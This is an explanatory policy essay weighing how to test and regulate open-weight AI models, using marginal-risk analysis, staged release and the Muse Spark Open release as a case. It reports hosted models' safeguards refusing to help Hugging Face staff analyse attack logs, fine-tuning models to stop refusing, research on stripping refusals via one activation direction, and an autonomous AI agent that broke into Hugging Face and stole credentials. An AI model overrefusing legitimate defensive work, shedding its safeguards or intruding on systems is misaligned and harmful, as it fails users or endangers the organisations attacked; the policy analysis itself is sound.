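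Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by Mira Murati, took a middle position in July. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends staged release, with developers choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. One step is fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, which Thinking Machines sells through its platform Tinker. Publication of the weights is not automatic, and a model that seems too risky today might become acceptable once defences improve.

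### Equal ability, equal tests

The case for equal treatment is that a hospital has reason to worry about any model, open or closed, that can help someone break into its network. Amodei argues that officials should not decide in advance whether open models are riskier, because testing can show whether they are. Exempting open models would also give developers a reason to publish weights to avoid the tests, as the White House's voluntary review may already do.

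The best answer is that hosted and published models need different tests, because using the same procedure for both would misjudge one of them. Suppose two companies train models with identical abilities. One hosts its model behind filters and monitors its customers, while the other publishes the weights. If both companies test only the version they release, the published model may look almost as safe as the hosted one because it refuses the same requests. If both test with the safeguards removed, the hosted model looks as dangerous as the published one, although its customers cannot easily access that version.

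Meta evidently recognises the difference. In the model card for Muse Spark Open, which Lambert quotes, Meta says it gave the model extra safety training to resist misuse when running without other guardrails. It also recommends that users add their own guardrails, advice that banks may well follow but criminals will not.

Given this reply, regulators should set the same limit on acceptable risk for open and closed models and let developers count only the safeguards that will still work after release. The reply does not justify lighter testing for open models.

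### Does irreversibility call for stricter tests?

Amodei gives irreversibility as one reason why open weights may be riskier, and the letter's signatories accept the underlying fact. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter:

expected harm = chance that the tests missed a danger × harm per week × number of weeks it lasts

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests missed a danger. A host might fix it in a week, but published weights might keep causing harm for a year, until people have strengthened their defences. If the weekly harm is the same, the expected harm from publication is 52 times as high. To match the host's expected harm, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a missed danger to about 0.1 per cent.

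No existing test can provide that much confidence. The argument therefore supports staged release at least as strongly as it supports harder tests, because developers who host a model first can find problems while they can still fix them.

Supporters of open weights reply that permanence is also a benefit. When the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, customers around the world lost two models at once. A hospital that runs downloaded weights cannot lose its model that way. Also, if another developer published an equally capable model 13 weeks after the release in the example, the first release would be responsible for only 13 weeks of extra harm. That is still 13 times as much as for the hosted model, so the case for stricter tests is weaker but still stands.

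Zuckerberg adds that delaying American releases by even a month could cause the country to lose its lead. This argument is stronger against delaying a model altogether than against delaying only the release of its weights. A company can sell a hosted version while it finishes testing, so most customers still get the new model on time. The delay mainly affects those who need to run it on their own machines.

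### Should only the added risk count?

The usual method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask analysts to work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how serious it already is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
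4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found little evidence at the time that open models added to the risk of automated hacking, but considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. They also found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, so those studies could not show how much risk open models had added.

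The US government took a similar approach in 2024. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, examined whether widely available weights would make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction or for attackers to automate hacking. It recommended against restricting open weights at that time, but wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. It also warned that experts knew little about how well different safeguards worked, and that safeguards available only to closed models might provide significant extra protection. The models it considered were far weaker than those of 2026, so its recommendation is now useful mainly as history.

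Developers have since used marginal risk to justify their own releases. Wallace and colleagues did so for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines for its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff tested both models for dangerous knowledge, misuse with tools, and harmful answers to text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found they remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

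Thinking Machines has reported more about its tests than most developers of open-weight models have. However, it describes training its models only to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking. Someone who gave Inkling that extra training might make it more capable in those areas than Thinking Machines' tests showed.

Critics object that small increases in risk accumulate, so the total can exceed what society would tolerate even if every developer passes the test. A regulator could prevent this by measuring all releases against a fixed starting point, but a single developer cannot, because it controls only its own model.

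The order of releases would also matter under a rule based on marginal risk. Lambert reports that in one week of October, Reflection AI and Mistral announced strong models, but Meta published the weights of a better one before either had released theirs. Under such a rule, the first company to publish would have to justify the new level of danger, and the others could use its model as the baseline. A developer could avoid a difficult assessment by waiting for a competitor to go first.

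Defenders of marginal risk reasonably reply that if equally dangerous weights are already available, blocking one more release prevents very little harm, however high the total risk has become. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible way to judge what blocking a particular model would achieve, but a poor way to judge whether the overall danger is acceptable. The government may need to respond to that danger by other means, such as paying for better defences.

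Developers also can't use marginal risk as a reason to skip testing. Lambert places Muse Spark Open somewhere above GLM-5.2 in general performance but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were both already available. Meta's release is therefore less likely to have added much to what attackers could do. But general performance is a poor guide to biological risk, so Meta still had to test for that separately.

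### Who can afford the tests?

Many opponents of mandatory testing worry more about which developers will still be able to build models than about any one model. The Trump adviser David Sacks wrote in July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a law firm's commentary, calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle but observes that it suits a well-capitalised company.

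The burden of testing depends heavily on what the model cost to develop. A $2 million programme of worst-case testing would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $200 million model, which should not deter anyone, but 40 per cent to the cost of a $5 million model. Most models that cheap are not very dangerous, and Amodei would exempt them. The difficult cases are models that a small company has distilled from a much stronger one, because they may be both cheap and dangerous.

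Start-ups also depend on weights that other developers publish. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its model Inkling. If testing rules led fewer developers to publish weights, new companies would find it harder to start.

Governments can choose who pays for testing. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 themselves in July, and they could offer to test small developers' models before release. Delay would then be the main drawback, and the offer would be less attractive if developers had to wait months for an appointment or if large companies got priority.

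Repeated tests would cost more. According to Axios, Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports. OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. For open weights, later tests could help warn likely targets, but the first test matters most because the developer can still act on the results.

Zuckerberg makes a broader argument about power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win in court even when wrong, but trials would be fairer if everyone had one. He expects the same in computer security, where widely available AI would help people repair their systems. The argument works when both sides in a contest benefit about equally. Amodei doubts that they do in biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but a vaccine takes years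 to develop and distribute even in the best case. Zuckerberg replies that such attacks have been possible for decades and have rarely happened, and says society should adjust if harmful examples appear.

The low number of past attacks is evidence of low risk, but it comes from a period when attackers needed scarce expertise, which a more capable model might supply. Waiting for attacks before requiring tests is also an odd policy for open weights, since by then the developer could not withdraw the model. Zuckerberg's concern about concentrated power is a weak reason to skip a test for help with biological weapons, but it is a good reason to keep tests narrow and their rules public, so that officials or large companies cannot use them to favor particular developers.

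### How strong is the record of misuse?

The best-documented misuse of open-weight models is producing sexual images. *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), by the British charity the Internet Watch Foundation, reports more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted on one dark-web forum in a month. The charity's analysts examined about half and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The charity linked the problem to image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which offenders could download and run offline undetected. This is strong, direct evidence of what happens when nobody can monitor a model or switch it off.

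The record for hacking is less clear. Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025 that malware it linked to the Russian group APT28 had used an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for stealing files. This was a real attack, but the malware reached the model through an online service, so a host could have blocked it. The ransomware built around gpt-oss-20b that the security company ESET reported finding a month later was a prototype by researchers at New York University.

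Investigators probably miss many cases of misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it could describe the campaign in detail because the requests had passed through its servers. A developer would have no such record of an attack that used downloaded weights, so we can't tell from the published cases whether attackers prefer open or closed models.

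The argument about biological weapons rests on tests and forecasts. Neither Amodei nor Zuckerberg cites an attack in which an open-weight model helped. People have published thousands of models with their refusals removed, which shows how easily dangerous help could become available, but not how often anyone has used it.

### What have open weights made possible?

The clearest example of an open-weight model helping defenders comes from a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff instead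 ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs on the company's systems.

This is good first-hand evidence that an open model did a job that the available closed ones would not. But it is one incident, described by a company whose business depends on open models, and both Nvidia and Zuckerberg rely on it heavily. Zuckerberg cites it as an example of using open models to patch vulnerabilities, whereas Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack. Closed-model providers could reduce the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. Hugging Face itself says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It also did not know whether the attacker had used an open or a closed model when it published its account.

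GLM-5.2 was useful in this incident because it would process material that looked like an attack. If a regulator allowed publication only when a model reliably refused such material, and those refusals did survive fine-tuning, defenders would lose this help. A rule aimed at the most dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks unaided, would hinder them less.

Other claims about defence are weaker. Sacks pointed to a developer who said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after American models refused to. SiliconANGLE notes that this was one user's claim rather than a benchmark result.

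The best-documented benefits of open weights are in research. Thinking Machines cites studies that used them to show how shallow refusals are. One found that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity could remove refusals, and another found that refusals depend mostly on the first few words of an answer. Outsiders could hardly have learned this by prompting a closed model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

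However, much of this research used models far smaller than today's leading ones. It shows that good open weights are valuable, but not that every new frontier model must be open. Developers could also let vetted researchers examine a model's weights under supervision before release. That would work well for some projects, though it would give the developer a say in who studies the model's faults.

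### What would each regime have required of Muse Spark Open?

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 and promised to publish the full evaluation report later. It had already hosted Muse Spark 1.2, and Lambert thinks the open model is most likely that version with extra safety training. Policymakers could have regulated the open release in several ways, which differ mainly in how much evidence Meta would have needed before release and who would have judged it.

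| Regime | What Meta would have had to do before publishing | Who could have stopped the release |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell officials about the model and its release plan | Meta |
| Early government access, as Zuckerberg proposes | Share checkpoints and technical staff | Meta |
| Mandatory testing without a pass mark | Complete the tests and report the results | Meta |
| Mandatory testing with a pass mark | Show that the model met a legal limit on risk | The regulator, if the model failed |
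| Staged release | Show at each step that wider access was safe | Meta or a regulator, depending on the rule |
| Licensing | Obtain official approval | The licensing authority |
| Ban above a threshold | Show that the model was below the threshold | Nobody, if it was below; the law, if it was above |

Notification would have changed little, because officials already had about two months' warning and could have tested the hosted version. Meta said in August that it would open more models, and Lambert reports that its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had already named Muse Spark 1.2 as one of them. Notification would help more with a company that releases weights without warning.

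Zuckerberg's checkpoints would give officials more to examine, especially if they need time to repair government systems. But a model can gain important abilities late in training, so a checkpoint may be safer than the finished model. Officials would also need to see the version with the extra safety training and know whether fine-tuning could undo that training.

Mandatory testing would have most directly addressed what was missing in October, because Meta would have had to finish its assessment before releasing the model. A well-designed rule would also have required tests of fine-tuning attacks. But Anthropic's statement does not specify what should happen to a model that does badly. Unless the rule included a pass mark, Meta could have reported an alarming result and released the model anyway. To set a pass mark, the regulator would need to say in advance how much biological or hacking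 ability is too much, which nobody has yet done convincingly.

Meta had already completed one stage of release by hosting Muse Spark 1.2. *Beyond the Binary* would make further openness depend on demonstrated safety, so Meta would also have needed evidence that moving from hosting to releasing weights was acceptable. Thinking Machines admits that it has not worked out what evidence should justify each step or what should pause the process. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Under that restriction, Muse Spark Open would not have been an open-weight release.

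Licensing would have given the decision to someone other than the company that benefits from publishing. It would also have let an agency delay a competitor or favour an ally, which is a serious concern given how secretive the existing American review is. A licensing authority would need public criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

The effect of a ban on Muse Spark Open would have been the least predictable. A limit of 10^25 FLOP might have covered the model, while a limit of 10^26 almost certainly would not have. A limit based on the best open weights already available would probably have allowed it too, unless it was unusually strong in biology. The ban on Chinese models that officials reportedly considered in July would not have applied to it.

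Of these options, mandatory testing with a pass mark fits the arguments best, provided the limit covers only the most severe dangers and the tests include versions of the model with altered weights. Meta would have to show its evidence before releasing the weights, which can't be undone, but an official wouldn't have to approve every release. For Muse Spark Open, the immediate drawback would have been a later download date, since customers could already use version 1.2 on Meta's servers.
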